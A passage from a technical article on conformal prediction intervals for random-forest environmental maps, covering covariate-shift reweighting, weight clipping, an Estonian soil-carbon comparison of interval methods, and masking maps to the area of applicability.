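This holds for any model, however bad, and any number of calibration points. (With fewer than nine calibration points, the required rank for a 90% interval is higher than $n$, and the interval has to be infinite.)

The proof assumes that the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not when the calibration points are samples from Europe and the new point is a pixel in central Africa.

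Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. If the intervals contain the true value in 95% of cases on nine-tenths of the land and in 45% on the rest, the overall coverage is still 90%. The basic version also gives every pixel the same interval width. Conformalized quantile regression lets the width vary between places. It starts from the interval of a quantile model and moves both ends by the same amount everywhere, until the interval covers the right share of calibration points. But if the quantile model is a forest, its interval is constant beyond the training range and stays constant after the correction.

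### Why reweighting stops at the edge of the data

Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift. They weight each calibration error by how much more common its conditions are among the new points than in the calibration data:

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{density of } x \text{ among new points}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in calibration data}}.$$

Each calibration point then has a share $p_i$ of the total weight, and the new point has a share $p_{n+1}$:

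$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)},\qquad p_{n+1}=\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)}.$$

The method now adds up the calibration points' shares in order of error, starting with the smallest. The half-width $q$ is the error at which the total first reaches $1-\alpha$. The new point's error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. With equal weights, this is the ordinary procedure.

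They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise aircraft wing sections make in an air flow. In each of 5,000 repetitions, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the rest. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the test points. When they resampled the test points to shift two of the five predictors, coverage fell to 82.2%. Using the correct weights raised it to 90.8%, and using weights estimated from the data raised it to 91.0%.

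To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to distinguish new points from calibration points. The weight of a point $x$ is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the point is new. A mapmaker could do the same, using pixels as the new points and samples as the calibration points.

The theory requires that any conditions found among the new points also have some chance of occurring in the calibration data. If a pixel has conditions that never occur there, the denominator of $w(x)$ is zero and the weight is infinite. The trouble starts well before that. With 99 calibration points that each have a weight of 1, the interval is finite only if

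$$\frac{99}{99+w(x)}\ge 0.9,$$

which means that $w(x)$ can be at most 11. Once the pixel's conditions are more than 11 times as common on the map as in the calibration data, the 90% interval is infinite. *Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026), on a version of the method that calibrates separately around each new point, treats this as a safeguard, because an infinite interval is better than one based on too few relevant calibration points. It contains the true value, but tells a map user no more than a blank pixel would.

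An infinite interval would at least warn the user, much as a pixel outside the AOA does, but estimated weights can keep the interval finite. In the wing experiment, a random forest classifier sometimes gave a point a probability of exactly 1. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the weight at 99. With 1,000 calibration points of average weight 1, a new point with a weight of 99 has 9% of the total weight, so its 90% interval stays finite even if no calibration point resembles it.

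Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, show that very large weights can cause the intervals to cover too little. They cap the weights at a limit $B$ while estimating them and raise the target coverage to compensate. The amount they need to make up for is

$$\Delta_B=\mathbb E\big[\max(w(x)-B,\,0)\big],$$

averaged over the calibration distribution. Suppose 5% of the new points come from conditions that make up only one in 10,000 of the calibration distribution. The weight there is about 500. With a cap of 10, $\Delta_B$ is about 0.05, so a user who wants 90% coverage has to aim for about 95%.

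This remedy also has a limit. If a tenth of a map has conditions that the sample almost never includes, $\Delta_B$ is about 0.1 whatever the cap, and the target rises from 90% to 100%, which only infinite intervals can guarantee. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) extends the theory to weights with infinite variance but still requires the calibration data to have some chance of including every kind of new point. As with weighted cross-validation, there are no errors to weight in conditions without data, which the AOA is meant to exclude.

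### Five interval methods for Estonian soil carbon

Hints, Aunap and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping*, published in August, compared intervals with the AOA on a real map. They had 1,004 measurements of organic carbon in Estonian soils and 16 predictors, including soil properties, vegetation, terrain and land use. Using five-fold cross-validation, they calculated 90% intervals with five methods:

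- a quantile regression forest
- conformalized quantile regression, with one correction for the whole country
- the same method with a separate correction for each of four land uses
- a second random forest that learns from the predictors how large the errors are
- split conformal prediction with one width for each land use.

Widths in the table are averages, in percentage points of soil carbon.

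| Method | Width | Coverage | Width, wetlands | Coverage, wetlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression forest | 19.7 | 92% | 38.0 | 97% |
| Conformalized, one correction | 20.4 | 90% | 40.3 | 100% |
| Conformalized, by land use | 20.6 | 92% | 29.7 | 89% |
| Forest trained on errors | 21.3 | 94% | 42.6 | 94% |
| Split conformal, by land use | 27.8 | 91% | 24.1 | 91% |

All five methods covered at least 90% of the measurements overall. The quantile forest was already close to the target, so the conformal corrections had little to fix. Coverage varied more between methods on wetlands, from 89% to 100%, but with only 35 wetland samples, that is a difference of four samples. The intervals were also very wide, averaging about four times the median prediction on arable land.

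Interval width did not show which places were outside the AOA. The rank correlation between the DI and interval width was very low for most methods. For the forest trained on errors it was −0.24, so its intervals tended to be narrower in less familiar conditions. Pixels outside the AOA generally had slightly wider intervals, but not for every method or region. Some of these pixels had narrow intervals, and many pixels well inside the AOA had wide ones. Hints and colleagues conclude that the two measures describe different problems.

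This is expected from how the methods work. The widths mostly followed the response, since soils with more carbon also vary more, and a random forest's intervals do not grow beyond the training range. But Estonia is a mild test because only about 1.7% of its pixels were outside the AOA, so there were few very unfamiliar places where the intervals could have widened. The study also does not report how often the intervals contained the true value at high DIs. The conference abstract for *Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping* mentions preliminary results in which high DIs often coincided with wider intervals and poorer coverage, though not for all soils and land covers.

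### Masking first, then intervals

Hints and colleagues recommend reporting intervals together with the AOA, or leaving out the predictions outside it. The simplest way to combine the two is to remove the pixels outside the AOA, where training data are lacking, and give intervals for the rest to describe the noise and the remaining uncertainty.

After a map is masked to the AOA, its prediction intervals should be calibrated again with only the calibration points inside the AOA. Suppose a tenth of the calibration points lie outside the AOA, and the intervals cover 94% of the points inside and 54% of those outside, or 90% overall. Someone who masks the map but keeps these intervals will publish ranges that are wider than 90% coverage requires.

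Keeping only the calibration and new points inside the area of applicability preserves the conformal guarantee, as long as the modeller calculates the dissimilarity index and its threshold from the training part of the data alone. Whether a point is inside then depends only on its own predictors, and the same rule applies to both sets. If the points were exchangeable before the selection, those that pass it are exchangeable too.

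Clustered samples are not exchangeable with the pixels of a map even before masking, so the calibration errors also need weights. Masking removes the pixels with no similar training data, which would have the largest weights, but some difficult pixels remain. In the plant species map, the western Amazon was inside the AOA with only a handful of similar training sites, and its weights could still be large enough to make the intervals infinite. Requiring a minimum local point density would make the mask stricter.

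Intervals for single pixels also can't be combined into an interval for a region without accounting for the correlation between their errors. If pixel errors have a standard deviation of 200 and are independent, the average error over 10,000 pixels has a standard deviation of 2. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, that standard deviation rises to 63. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* calls this one of the largest gaps in current mapping practice, and masking doesn't help close it.

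Some evidence suggests that the combination works, but most of it is indirect. In the Amazon simulations by Linnenbrink and colleagues, limiting the map to the AOA brought the cross-validated error closer to the true error. That result concerns the average error, so intervals could still be too narrow in some places and too wide in others.

Haußmann and colleagues tested intervals on a curve with a single predictor, using training data from only part of its range. They compared a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network, a repulsive ensemble and a network with conformal intervals. Inside the training range, the intervals from all four had close to their stated coverage at every level tested. When the test included points beyond that range, none of the four achieved the stated coverage. This supports using intervals only where there are training data, but the test used a known boundary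 on one predictor rather than one that had to be identified with a DI among dozens of predictors.

The missing experiment is to compare the coverage of the same intervals inside and outside the AOA, ideally after holding out whole regions. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* describes holding out a region or biome as the only direct test of epistemic uncertainty under the conditions that matter. The comparison would need a fair number of measurements outside the AOA. With 100, an observed coverage of 90% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. If 1.7% of the Estonian samples were outside, the same share as for the pixels, there would be 17 of them and the standard error would be 7 points, too large to distinguish 90% coverage from 80%.
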